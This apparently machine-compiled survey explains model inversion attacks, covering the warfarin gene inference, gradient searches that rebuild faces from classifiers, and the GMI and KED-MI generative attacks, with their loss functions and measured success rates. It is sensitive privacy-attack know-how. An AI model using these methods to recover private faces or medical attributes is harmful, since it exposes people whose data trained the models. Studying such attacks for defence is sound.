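# Model inversion: reconstructing training data from a trained model, and the risk to automakers and to privacy

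## What model inversion is and what an attacker needs

Model inversion is a family of attacks in which someone with access to a trained machine-learning model, but not to its training data, uses the model to recover some of that data or facts about the people it describes. The data may be patients' records, photographs of faces, or the road footage on which an automaker trains its driving software. Companies often publish a model, sell it or build it into a product while keeping the training data private. Fang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) warn in *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* that people may wrongly expect private examples to be secure inside the trained network. The research began in 2014 with a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin, and has since spread to images, text and graphs (records of links, such as who is friends with whom).

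### How a classifier works, and how to run it backwards

The usual target is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) describes attacks on several face recognisers. One recogniser takes a black-and-white photograph, stored as a list of about 10,000 brightness values, and classifies it as one of 40 people. It does this through a long chain of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers, called the model's weights or parameters.

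Before training, the weights are random and the output is useless. In each round of training, the engineers feed in photographs with known names, compute a loss (a number that grows with the size of the error), and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that makes the loss smaller. They get that direction from the gradient, a list that shows how fast the loss would rise or fall if each weight alone changed slightly. After many rounds, errors become rare. The engineers could then delete every photograph and the classifier would work exactly as before, because it uses only the weights.

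Many classifiers compute a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each class and choose the class with the highest score. A model trained to recognize 40 people might give a photograph 0.93 for Anna, 0.04 for Ben and close to 0 for the other 38. Fredrikson and his co-authors found that commercial face-recognition services commonly returned these scores along with the name.

Training holds the photographs fixed and adjusts the weights. An attacker can do the opposite, and hold the weights fixed while adjusting the photograph. Starting from a blank image, the attacker computes the gradient of Anna's score with respect to the input, which gives for every pixel whether brightening or darkening it would raise the score. Then comes a small step in that direction, and another:

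new image = old image − step size × gradient of (1 − confidence for Anna)

The attacker needs Anna's name, or whatever label the system uses for her, but doesn't need a picture of her. On small, simple networks, this is enough to reconstruct a recognisable face.

On large networks it usually fails. There are far more ways to arrange 10,000 pixels than there are photographs, and many arrangements that look like static also score highly. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, note that a search over inputs with nothing else to guide it usually ends in noise. So the attacker adds a second term to the quantity being minimised. In the general form that Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Inversion Attacks*, give, it reads:

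cost = mismatch with the target class + λ × implausibility of the image

Here λ sets how much plausibility counts. The second term holds the prior, which is what the attacker already knows about what plausible data look like. Early priors were crude, such as a penalty on images whose neighbouring pixels differ too sharply. They remove static but include no information about what eyes or noses look like.

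### Image generators and public data

A much richer prior comes from a generative adversarial network, which is really two networks trained against each other. The generator takes a latent vector, a short list of random numbers, and turns it into an image. The discriminator takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from a collection of real ones and not from the generator. *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* writes D(x) for the discriminator's output on an image x, and G(z) for the image that the generator makes from a latent vector z. That 2014 paper sets out a single quantity over which the two networks compete:

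average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random latent vectors

The first part is high when the discriminator gives real images a probability near one, and the second when it gives generated images a probability near zero. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the total and the generator to lower it. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the ideal case, in which the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones and the discriminator can do no better than output one half. Real networks are not guaranteed to reach this state. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) points out that the proof that the game converges depends on convexity, a mathematical property that deep networks lack. An attacker can still use an imperfect generator, because it still produces faces.

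Once the generator exists, the attacker searches over latent vectors instead of pixels. The generator turns each candidate vector z into a face, and the target model gives that face a score for Anna. The gradient of the score, computed back through both networks, shows how to change z. Almost every candidate is now a plausible face, whether or not it resembles Anna, so sharpness alone is not evidence that the attack worked.

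To train the generator, the attacker needs public data, in this case photographs of other people. Anyone can collect these from the web, and they need not include anyone in the private training set. According to Zhou and colleagues, many attacks assume that the attacker has plentiful public data and no private records. They add that a learned prior helps only to the extent that its distribution matches that of the private data. For example, a generator trained on passport photographs would be of little help in reconstructing faces filmed by a ceiling camera.

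### What the attacker can see of the model

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients through it. Anyone who downloads a published model has this access. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, so the attack's success depends heavily on what the outputs contain.

If the model's outputs include confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time and measuring how the score changes. This is slow. Fredrikson and colleagues needed about two queries per pixel at roughly 70 milliseconds each, or about 24 minutes for a single step. With access to the weights, a complete attack on either of their two larger networks took between 11 and 22 minutes, and they estimated that the same attack would take 50 to 80 days using only queries. Later methods need fewer queries, partly because they work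 with a latent vector, which has far fewer entries than an image has pixels.

In the label-only case, the model returns only a name. A small change to the image usually leaves that name the same, so the attacker can't tell whether the change helped. The attacker can still measure how much an image can change before the name does, and move towards images that the model labels as Anna even after larger changes. Zhou and colleagues consider recovery feasible in this case, though it gives the attacker the least information.

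Published descriptions of the access an attack needs are not always reliable. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) cites the same 2020 attack as an example of both black-box and white-box access. The attack uses the target model's gradients, so it needs white-box access.

### Three meanings of "reconstructing training data"

Researchers use the name model inversion for attacks with quite different results, and the difference matters more than any detail of method.

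The face that Fredrikson and colleagues rebuilt from a name is a class representative, a reconstruction that shows what a class looks like without copying any one training example. The search followed the features that set that person apart from the other 39 across several photographs. How much a representative reveals depends on the class. A representative of "cat" harms nobody, but when the class is one person, the representative is a likeness of that person. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) still objects to calling this a breach of the training data's privacy, because the recovered features belong to the class as a whole. It makes an exception for extreme overfitting in which one training sample makes up the entire class.

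A hidden attribute is a missing entry in the record of a known person. In an example from the same 2015 paper, the attacker knew a survey respondent's other answers and used a model trained on lifestyle surveys to infer whether that respondent had admitted to cheating on a partner. With white-box access, the guesses were considerably more precise for people whose answers were in the training set than for people whose answers weren't. The model was therefore leaking something about its own respondents, beyond the general statistics that might support such a guess about anybody. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022) calls this kind of attack attribute inference and notes that others call it model inversion.

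Haim and colleagues provide the clearest case of recovering actual training examples from a classifier. They trained a small network on 500 pictures to tell animals from vehicles. Then, using only the network's weights, with no generator or public data, they recovered images that closely match individual training pictures.

Sources disagree about what model inversion can recover because they have different results in mind. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, writes that it produces images similar in meaning to the training set and cannot directly reconstruct the training data. Fang and colleagues write that it allows an attacker to "fully reconstruct the training samples". NIST's description is accurate for attacks that search for images that raise a classifier's confidence score, because the search does not favour a particular training photograph over a good composite. Zhou and colleagues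 describe the field as a whole better when they write that attacks usually recover representative examples, attributes or a subset of the data, and rarely all of it.

### Attacks that resemble model inversion

Several other attacks also target a trained model or its training process. Membership inference determines whether a given record was in the training set, which can itself be damaging if, say, the set consists of patients with a rare disease. Property inference reveals something about the training set as a whole, such as the fraction of records with a sensitive attribute. Model stealing uses queries to build a copy of the model, which threatens the owner's investment more than the people in the data. Extraction gets a generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, to output exact or nearly exact copies of training examples. When several parties train a model jointly and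 share only their training updates, gradient inversion reconstructs the inputs from those updates.

The terms here are also easy to confuse, because NIST calls model stealing "model extraction", which is different from extracting training data. NIST points out that stealing a model is often a step towards other attacks. An attacker who has recovered the weights through queries can then mount the stronger attacks that need white-box access.

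### Why a good model still holds on to particular examples

A class representative requires only that the model has learned what the class looks like. Recovering an actual training example requires more, namely that the example left a trace of its own in the weights. Memorisation is the name for this, a model's retention of details of particular training examples beyond the general pattern. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a precise version for labels. Train the model many times with a certain example in the training set, and many times without it, and compare:

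memorisation = chance of the right label when trained with the example − chance of the right label when trained without it

An ordinary picture of a sparrow scores near zero, because a model trained on the other sparrow pictures can still label it correctly. A picture of a bird at an odd angle in thick foliage may score close to one. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorised when the score exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5.

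Feldman argues that on realistic data a model must memorise some training examples to do as well as possible on new data, contrary to the long-standard view that memorising is a failure to generalise. Most large collections have a long tail of rare kinds of example, many of which turn up only once. Some of these single examples are outliers that will never recur, while others belong to kinds that will appear again in use. With only one example of each, the training procedure cannot tell the two apart, and if it ignores them all, the model gets the recurring kinds wrong. In one worked case, with 50,000 possible kinds and 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples appear once, and not fitting them raises the error rate by about seven percentage points, from about 15%.

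Measurements on trained networks support the argument. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) found that some memorised training examples significantly improve accuracy on similar test images. Feldman notes that limiting memorisation therefore reduces accuracy on such data, and that the reduction can be larger for less frequent groups. This also applies to differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record can change the trained model.

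One set of weights can both learn a rule and memorize exceptions to it. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) illustrate this with English verbs. A language model learns the rule that turns "jump" into "jumped" and also stores the fact that "go" becomes "went". They analysed a simplified learner whose training labels mostly follow a rule while the rest are random, so it can only get the random ones right by storing them. Given enough parameters beyond what the rule needs, it can do both, and modern networks tend to have parameters to spare.

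Feldman's measure concerns labels, however. A high score means that the example changed the model's behaviour, but it does not show that someone could rebuild the picture from the weights. The attacks that produce class representatives do not depend on memorisation either. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024) tested one such attack on a face recogniser at successive stages of training. The reconstructed face grew more like the person's training photographs as training went on, and the attack worked well once the model generalised well enough. Preventing overfitting may therefore protect unusual photographs in the training set, but it gives little protection to a person whose face is a class.

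## Inferring patients' genes and rebuilding faces: the first attacks

The earliest model inversion attack tried to infer a hidden attribute of a known patient, a gene variant in their medical record. It targeted a formula for prescribing the blood thinner warfarin, which is hard to dose because the right amount can differ tenfold between patients. Too little puts a patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding, so doctors usually start everyone on the same dose and adjust it over weeks of clinic visits. Two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, affect how the body responds to the drug. An international consortium had pooled patient records from nine countries and fitted the formula to predict the dose from these genes, age, height, weight, race and other medical details.

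Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, tested whether an attacker could work backwards from such a formula's output to its inputs. Medical researchers often publish the formula in a journal but keep their patients' records private, so an attacker could get the formula without breaking into anything. The consortium had released its records with the names removed, which let the researchers check the attacker's guesses. The team fitted a linear model, a weighted sum of the inputs, to 2,644 patients and set aside another 853.

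### How the attack infers a gene

The attacker in this study could run the model and knew the patient's stable warfarin dose. The attacker also knew how common each value of each attribute is and how large the model's errors tend to be, which studies commonly publish. In the weaker version of the attack, the attacker knew basic facts such as the patient's age, race, height and weight. In the stronger version, the attacker knew everything in the record except the genes. Both versions require a lot of information about the patient, and a stranger would rarely have the warfarin dose, though an insurer or a relative might.

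The attacker tries each possible gene variant in turn, runs the model forward with that variant filled in, and checks how well the predicted dose fits the real one. The attacker then picks a variant by the maximum a posteriori rule:

guess = the variant with the highest value of (prior probability of the variant × likelihood of the observed dose given that variant)

As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose that 70% of people have variant A of some gene and 30% have variant B, and that a patient takes an unusually low dose. For someone of her age and weight, the model predicts a high dose with A and a low dose with B, so the likelihood of her actual dose is 0.1 under A and 0.6 under B. Multiplying each variant's frequency by its likelihood gives 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for A and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for B. The posterior probability of B is therefore 0.18/(0.07 + 0.18) = 0.72, which makes B the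 best guess, whereas without the dose it would have been A.

If other attributes are missing too, the attacker sums the products over all their possible values. The attacker knows how common each attribute is but not which attributes go together, so treats them as independent. Given only this information, the rule minimises the expected number of wrong guesses, but it can do badly when the attributes are strongly linked.

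For VKORC1, where a patient has one of three combinations, always guessing the most common one is right 36% of the time. The attack was right up to 58% of the time, and a model trained directly on the full records to predict the gene did only about five percentage points better. For CYP2C9, neither the attack nor the directly trained model beat the 75% accuracy of always guessing the most common combination, so the limit seems to come from linear models and not from the attack.

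### What privacy would have cost the patients

The obvious remedy was differential privacy, which adds noise during training. A number called ε sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller ε means more noise. When Fredrikson and colleagues attacked linear models trained this way with ε at 1, their guesses about VKORC1 were only about five points better than the baseline. With ε near 20, the attack worked almost as well as it did on the ordinary model.

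They then simulated a clinical trial to see how the noise would affect patients. Each simulated patient started on one of three doses: the standard 10 milligrams a day, the dose from the ordinary genetic model, or the dose from a private version of that model. A physiological model predicted how the patient's blood would respond over 90 days, while the simulation adjusted the dose at each clinic visit as doctors would. They used published medical statistics to convert the clotting measurements into risks of stroke, bleeding and death.

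With ε at 5 or below, the private models generally increased these risks compared with the standard dose, by a factor of up to 1.26. They showed signs of reducing risk only with ε at 20 or above, where they did little to protect patients' genetic privacy. No setting in the trial was both safe and private, so a hospital that wanted to protect that privacy would have done better to keep the standard dose, which doesn't use genetic information and so can't leak it.

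This result covers two ways of adding noise, and the patients were simulated. Real randomised trials had not yet confirmed that genetic dosing helps at all. The researchers allowed that future methods might strike a better balance. *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression* (2015) studied private regression again, using the same records, the same attack and the same kind of simulation. The 2014 figures are therefore a warning about the methods of the time and do not set a limit on what differential privacy can achieve.

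### From three gene variants to ten thousand pixels

The warfarin attack has to try every possible value of the missing attribute. This is easy when there are only three gene combinations, but a photograph has too many possible values to try them all.

The method did not always work well, even when the number of possible values was small. In 2015 Fredrikson and colleagues tried it on decision trees, models that reach a prediction through a series of simple questions. One tree was trained on a US survey with 16,127 usable responses. With black-box access, they tried to identify respondents who had said they watched an X-rated film in the past year, but about 60% of the people they picked out had not said so.

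White-box access removed these false alarms. BigML, the service that hosted the trees, also published how many training respondents had followed each path through a tree, and a new version of the attack used those counts. Everyone it picked out had answered yes, but it found only 0.7% of the people who had, or about 20. In the much smaller survey about cheating on a partner, it found 21%, or about 12 people. An attack like this is of little use for exposing a whole survey, but it is almost certainly right about the few people it picks out.

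For faces, the researchers switched to the gradient search on confidence scores. They tried it on three recognisers, each trained on seven photographs of each of the 40 people. The simplest, a softmax regression, has no hidden layers, only one weight per pixel for each person. The second has one hidden layer and the third has two. Reconstructing a face from the softmax regression took 1.4 seconds on average.

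To test whether people could recognise the reconstructed faces, the team hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw a reconstruction beside five photographs and either picked the matching person or answered that the person was not there. In 80% of the tests, the five included a photograph of the right person that the recogniser had not trained on. For the simplest recogniser, the workers answered correctly 75% of the time overall. When the right person was present, they identified that person up to 87% of the time. Picking at random from the six answers would succeed about 17% of the time.

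The paper also gives a figure of close to 95%, but only for "skilled" workers, who had done at least five tasks and got at least 75% of them right. Choosing workers by their scores inflates the figure. The wrong faces in each line-up were also random, so glasses or a beard could sometimes have been enough to identify the right one. The test shows that people can use a reconstruction to pick someone out of a very small group, which is much easier than finding one person among thousands.

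### Why the search broke down on larger networks

The two larger recognisers were more accurate than the simplest one, but the search produced worse pictures from them. The second gave a faint outline of a face and the third a blur, though workers still did at least twice as well as chance.

The likely reason is that hidden layers make the gradient harder to follow. In a softmax regression, the weights for one person form a single map of the pixels that set that person apart from the others, and following the gradient roughly reproduces that map. With hidden layers, the effect of one pixel depends on all the others, so the gradient keeps changing direction as the image changes, and the search can easily end in static. To get even a blurry image from the third network, the researchers had to search over the compressed codes it uses to represent images, and to remove noise and sharpen the picture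 at every step.

Colour photographs make the search harder still. Each pixel has three values instead of one, and everyday pictures vary in background, angle and lighting, so there may be no single typical picture for the search to move towards. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) reports an inversion attack on a deeper network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures of animals and vehicles. The attack did not produce any specific training image. Attackers made progress on such networks only later, by searching among the images that an image generator can produce.

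The 2015 paper suggests rounding the confidence scores as an easy defence for services that offer only black-box access. Rounding to the nearest 0.05 was enough to ruin the faces reconstructed from the simplest recogniser. But the researchers had not checked whether an attacker could adapt to the rounding, and it does not protect against someone who has the model's weights.

### Is a correct guess a leak?

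Soon after these papers appeared, some privacy researchers objected that the warfarin attack did not really attack the training data. People usually associate this objection with Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy. OpenDP's *cs208 annotated bibliography*, a course reading list, lists his 2016 blog post as a response to inference attacks on machine learning.

Shokri and colleagues explain the argument with an example close to the warfarin case. Suppose a model reveals that people with a certain visible trait tend to carry a gene for some disease. Anyone who knows this can infer something about the genes of a stranger with the trait, even if the stranger's records weren't used to train the model. The correlation holds for the whole population, so any accurate model would contain it, and the model's owner can't prevent the inference by choosing different patients or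 training more carefully.

Ten specialists in privacy and cryptography made the same point in a dispute over the US census. In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) give the example of a 40-year-old smoker, Mr. S. Medical studies show that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that Mr. S smokes can conclude that his risk is higher. The studies did not violate his privacy, since researchers had established the link before he was born. They write that to say otherwise is "to define science to be a privacy attack".

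The warfarin results mostly fit this description. The toy calculation above comes out the same whether or not the patient was in the training set. In the real experiment, the attack on VKORC1 was only about three points more accurate for the patients in the training set than for the 853 outside it. It beat the baseline by 22 points for the first group and by roughly 19 for the second. The small difference seems to be real, because a gap of this kind persisted when the researchers redrew the two groups 100 times.

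The objection also helps explain why protecting privacy harmed the simulated patients so much. Doctors and the attacker both rely on the relationship between gene and dose, so noise heavy enough to hide it from the attacker also hides it from the doctors.

There are two good replies. First, some of the early attacks did reveal more about people in the training data than about others. In the survey attacks by Fredrikson and colleagues, precision was up to 70 percentage points higher for respondents whose answers were in the training set than for the rest.

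The other reply is that an inference can harm people even when it comes from a general pattern. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, credit this point to the computer scientist Graham Cormode. A model that lets someone guess a person's private details more accurately puts that person at risk, whether or not they contributed data. For example, a model trained on a private set of hospital records may reveal how ethnicity relates to diagnosis, age and hospital charges, which is far less widely known than the fact that smoking causes cancer.

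### Two comparisons that separate the claims

Separating two questions makes these positions easier to judge. The first is whether a model leaks something about its training members, which researchers can test by running the same attack on members and on similar people outside the training set, then comparing the accuracy. The second is whether releasing the model helps an attacker at all, which they can test by comparing the attack with imputation (filling in the missing value from other data without using the model). A patient deciding whether to join a study should care most about the first comparison, while a hospital deciding whether to publish its model needs both.

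Jayaraman and Evans ran the second comparison on a large scale. Several earlier black-box attacks did worse than imputation, and in most of the tests they did worse than always guessing the most common value. The researchers then built their own white-box attack, which finds the ten units in the network whose activity correlates most strongly with the sensitive attribute and uses them to score each person.

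In one experiment, the target model, trained on 50,000 Texas hospital records, predicted which surgical procedure a patient had. The attacker had to pick the 100 patients, out of 10,000, most likely to be Hispanic. About 28% of patients in the data were Hispanic. The table shows the share of the 100 picks that were correct, by how many similar records the attacker already had.

| Attacker's access to the model | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
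|---|---|---|---|
| None (imputation) | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Black-box | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| White-box | 64% | 51% | 50% |

Attackers with 5,000 records of their own hardly needed the model. When they had only 50, imputation was no better than choosing patients at random, while the white-box attack was still right half the time. So the model did reveal information, but mainly about the patient population. The risk from most of these attacks was the same for people inside and outside the training set, and differentially private training did not reduce it. Bun and colleagues would expect this, since differential privacy still lets a model learn general patterns. The two sides agree on more of the facts than their language suggests, and disagree mostly over whether to call this a privacy violation.

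Researchers still dispute how much an attacker knows without the model. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025) argues that these tests often overstate the strength of imputation, because researchers give it data that match the training set unusually well. In one of its experiments, the attacker's data had the right correlation overall but not within each occupation. Imputation then did poorly in the most vulnerable occupations, and attacks that used the model did better. This is good evidence that a model can reveal patterns an attacker would otherwise get wrong. It does not show that people in the training set are at greater risk than others in the same occupation, which would require comparing the two groups.

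## Knowledge-enriched distributional attacks on face recognisers

Fredrikson and colleagues' gradient search failed on larger networks because almost nothing restricted it to realistic images. In *The Secret Revealer*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) solved much of this problem with generative model inversion (GMI), an attack that uses an image generator trained on public faces. A year later another group rebuilt GMI and raised its success rate on one face recogniser from 31% to 81%.

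### The first generative attack

GMI has two stages. In the first, the attacker trains a generator G and a discriminator D on public photographs, which don't need names attached. In this type of generative adversarial network, the discriminator gives each image a realism score with no upper limit, instead of a probability. The two networks compete over this quantity:

average of D(x) over public images − average of D(G(z)) over random latent vectors

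The discriminator is trained to increase the difference and the generator to reduce it. Zhang and colleagues added a reward for variety, equal to the distance between two generated images in the target model's internal features divided by the distance between their latent vectors. Without this reward, the generator might produce faces that all have the same features in the target model, leaving the search with nothing to guide it.

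In the second stage, both networks stay fixed and the attacker looks for the latent vector z that minimises

−D(G(z)) − λ × log(target model's confidence that G(z) shows the chosen person)

The first term is the prior loss, which penalises unrealistic images. The second is the identity loss, which dominates when λ is 100. The attacker runs 1,500 steps from each of five random starting points and keeps the result with the lowest identity loss.

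The researchers attacked three face recognisers trained on about 30,000 photographs of 1,000 celebrities from the CelebA dataset. They measured attack accuracy with a separate classifier that correctly identified about 96% of real photographs of these people. GMI reached 28% on VGG16, 44% on ResNet-152 and 46% on face.evoLVe, the most advanced of the three. Random guessing would score 0.1%. The old pixel search scored 0% on all three, even though the target models classified its meaningless patterns as the right people.

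They also ran the generator without the target model to see what the public photographs alone could reveal, and this scored 0% too. In an easier test, the attacker already had a photograph of the person with the middle of the face hidden. The generator alone scored 34% when it filled the gap, and GMI scored between 78% and 82%. The public photographs can make a face plausible, but the target model supplies the identity.

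Zhang and colleagues argue that accurate models are bound to leak in this way, and they prove a supporting theorem. As in the warfarin attack, the attacker's best estimate combines how common the hidden features are with how strongly the model links them to the label. If one model relies on these features more than another does for every label, the attacker's estimate from that model is at least as close to the truth. The theorem assumes that the attacker has a good prior and makes full use of it, so it does not predict how well a particular attack will do. But in their experiments, models that relied more on the hidden features were generally easier to attack.

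The same reasoning helps explain why differential privacy did little against GMI. Differential privacy still lets a model learn the shape of a class from many pictures. The researchers tested it on handwritten digits because they found it hard to train a useful face recogniser with this protection. Even with ε at 0.1, a very strict setting, the attack did better than filling in the digits from public data alone. Tightening ε from 1 to 0.1 sometimes helped the attacker.

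### What GMI left unused

Chen, Kahla and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks*, asked whether GMI still failed more than half the time because deep networks retain little about their training data or because the attack was poorly designed. They concluded that the design was at fault and pointed to two weaknesses.

One limitation of GMI is that its generator learns what faces look like in general, without learning which features the target model relies on. GMI does use the target model's internal features to reward variety, but it does not identify which private person each public face resembles.

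The other weakness is that GMI searches for a single latent vector per person. The private training set contains about 30 photographs of each person, with different expressions, angles and haircuts, so a range of images represents each class more naturally than a single image.

Their own attack, usually called KED-MI, changes both stages. "Knowledge-enriched" describes how it trains the generator, and "distributional" how it searches.

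### Training the generator with the target model's help

The attacker first runs every public photograph through the target model. None of the photographs shows anyone in the private training set, but the model can only classify faces as one of the K people in that set. It gives each photograph a soft label, which is a list of confidence scores for all K people. A stranger's photograph might get 0.4 for Anna, 0.1 for Ben and very little for anyone else, because the model associates some feature of the stranger's face, perhaps the shape of the brow, with Anna.

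The discriminator now has K + 1 classes, one for each private person and one for generated images. Its loss is the sum of two parts:

label loss = −average over public images of Σₖ Tₖ(x) log p(k | x)

realism loss = −[average of log D(x) over public images + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random latent vectors]

Here Tₖ(x) is the target model's confidence that the public image x shows person k, and p(k | x) is the discriminator's probability for the same person. D(x) is the total probability that the discriminator gives to the K people, which equals one minus its probability that the image is generated. The realism loss is the usual loss for training the discriminator and generator against each other on real and generated images. The label loss is new, and it is lowest when the discriminator reproduces the soft labels exactly. The discriminator has to learn to detect the features that the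 target model uses to tell people apart to get close to this minimum.

The generator then learns from the discriminator through a feature-matching loss. Let f(x) be the activity in one of the discriminator's middle layers when it looks at image x. The generator minimises

‖average of f(x) over public images − average of f(G(z)) over random latent vectors‖² + λ × entropy

The first term makes generated images resemble real ones, on average, in the features the discriminator has learned. Because the soft labels shaped those features, the generator has to preserve details the target model relies on, which a generator trained only for realism could blur or ignore.

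Entropy measures how evenly the target model spreads its confidence across people when it classifies a generated image. With 1,000 people, it is zero when all the confidence goes to one person and about 6.9 when the spread is even. Models tend to be confident about the images they trained on, so a penalty on entropy, with a small weight of 0.0001, steers the generator towards faces more like the private ones.

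### Fitting a distribution to each person

In the second stage, the generator and discriminator stay fixed. For each person k, the attacker learns a mean μ and a variance σ² for the latent vector, and draws vectors z′ from the normal distribution that they define. The two losses are

prior loss = −average of log D(G(z′))

identity loss = −average of log Tₖ(G(z′))

and the attacker minimises the prior loss plus 100 times the identity loss. One equation in the paper leaves out the logarithm in the identity loss, but the formula for estimating it from samples includes it. The logarithm matters most early in the search, when the target model's confidence may be close to zero. A rise from 0.001 to 0.002 hardly changes the confidence itself, but it lowers the negative logarithm by about 0.7.

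There is a technical obstacle, because gradient descent can't adjust μ and σ through a random draw. Chen and colleagues get round it with a standard device called reparameterisation:

z′ = σε + μ

All the randomness is now in ε, which comes from a fixed normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose one entry of the latent vector has μ = 0.4 and σ = 0.1, and the draw is ε = −1.2. Then z′ = 0.28, and the attacker can calculate exactly how z′ would change if μ or σ changed slightly. The search starts with μ at 0 and σ at 1 and runs for 1,500 steps. Afterwards the attacker can generate as many faces of the person as they like. The examples in the paper vary in pose, expression, hair and beard.

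### How well the attack worked

The main experiments used the same face collection as the GMI paper. Chen and colleagues trained the target models on 30,027 photographs of 1,000 people and the generator on 30,000 photographs of other people. All the images were 64 × 64 pixels. The researchers also reran GMI for comparison and scored each attack by its average accuracy over five reconstructions per person.

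| Target model | GMI in the original paper by Zhang and colleagues | GMI as re-run by Chen and colleagues | KED-MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 28% | 21% | 72% |
| ResNet-152 | 44% | 32% | 81% |
| face.evoLVe | 46% | 31% | 81% |

The version Chen and colleagues published at a computer vision conference in 2021 gives the same figures. KED-MI's accuracy rose to between 92% and 96% when the target only had to be among the evaluation classifier's top five predictions.

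GMI probably did worse in the re-run partly because it was scored differently. The original experiments kept the best of five attempts, judged by the identity loss, while the re-run averaged all five. A real attacker could also keep the best attempt, because computing the identity loss requires no private data. The re-run therefore slightly understates how well GMI performs, but KED-MI's average is still far above the original GMI scores.

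The evaluation classifier was a version of face.evoLVe fine-tuned on the target models' training photographs, so it might have favoured reconstructions from the face.evoLVe target. The equal score on ResNet-152 suggests that this made little difference, but it does not show whether people would agree with the classifier.

To find out which changes mattered, the researchers added them to GMI separately and together, with VGG16 as the target:

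| Version of the attack | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|
| GMI | 21% |
| With soft labels | 35% |
| With soft labels and the entropy penalty | 43% |
| With a distribution for each person | 47% |
| With soft labels and a distribution | 62% |
| With all three | 72% |

The distribution alone adds 26 points, and the two changes to the generator together add 22. All three changes together add 51, so the improvements hardly overlap. Learning a distribution makes individual faces more accurate, probably because the search has to find a whole region of latent vectors that the target model assigns to Anna. An isolated vector that fools the model by accident would not be enough, because its neighbours would score badly.

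The reconstructions also matched the real people better than GMI's did on some traits. An attribute classifier identified lipstick correctly in 74% of cases, compared with 57% for GMI, and sex in 94%, compared with 86%. On other traits, such as blond hair, there was almost no difference.

KED-MI beat GMI on other kinds of image too. On small colour pictures of animals and vehicles, with five private classes, accuracy rose from 56% to 96%. On chest X-rays labelled with seven conditions, it rose from 21% to 47%, where guessing would give about 14%. The X-ray comparison is less reliable than the one on faces, because the original GMI paper reports 71% on a very similar task, and the difference in scoring seems too small to explain the gap. A successful X-ray reconstruction would also reveal much less than a reconstructed face, because each class is a disease rather than a person.

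### Recovering a digit the attacker has never seen

An experiment with handwritten digits gives the clearest evidence of where the recovered information comes from. The target model had learned to recognise only the digits 0 to 4, while the attacker's public images contained only 5 to 9. GMI scored 8% and KED-MI 68%.

When the goal was to reconstruct a 0, GMI tended to generate a 6, whereas KED-MI generated a 0. The target model was trained only on the digits 0 to 4, so it classified the 6 as a 0 with high confidence. The evaluation classifier was trained on all ten digits and did not classify it as a 0.

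The attacker can't have copied a 0 from the public images, because they contained no 0s. The attacker learned the typical thickness, curves and closed loops of handwriting from those images, and learned from the target model that a loop without a tail counts as a 0. In the same way, strangers' photographs show how skin, eyes and noses look, and the face recogniser shows which combination belongs to Anna.

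The experiment is limited because 6, 8 and 9 all contain loops that resemble a 0. The choice of public data also strongly affects such results. GMI scored only 8% with the digits 5 to 9, but 92% with handwritten letters in *Variational Model Inversion Attacks* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2022). In *Rethinking Model Inversion Attacks With Patch-Wise Reconstruction*, Jang, Lyu and Yang (2023) object that letters are too helpful as public data, because O, I, Z and S look like 0, 1, 2 and 5. They used Korean characters instead, and GMI scored 76%. These groups used different target models and wrote some of the attack code themselves, so the public data may not explain the whole difference.

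Jang and colleagues also designed an attack for public data that look unlike the private data. Their discriminator evaluates overlapping patches of 8 by 8 pixels instead of the whole image, so the generator can combine strokes from the public data into shapes that don't appear there. The attack scored 99.8% on digits with only Korean characters as public data. Korean script has a circle and a straight line, which help with 0 and 1, but it has nothing as close to most of the other digits.

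### When the public faces don't match

In the main face experiments, the public and private photographs came from the same collection, with the same cropping and similar lighting and poses. Real attackers would seldom have such closely matched photographs. When Chen and colleagues instead trained the generator on FFHQ, a varied set of 70,000 faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr, KED-MI's accuracy on VGG16 fell from 72% to 36%. With FaceScrub, another set of celebrity photographs, it fell to 13%. GMI's accuracy fell to 15% with FFHQ and 3% with FaceScrub. The researchers suspect that results were worse with FaceScrub because of its low resolution, poor lighting and partly visible faces.

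An attacker can recover some of this lost accuracy. In the GMI experiments, replacing the matching public faces with photographs from another collection lowered accuracy by 21 to 30 points. Rotating the faces to level the eyes and cropping out the background restored about half to two thirds of the loss. The size of the public set mattered much less. When Zhang and colleagues cut it from 1,000 people to 100, accuracy fell by at most seven points.

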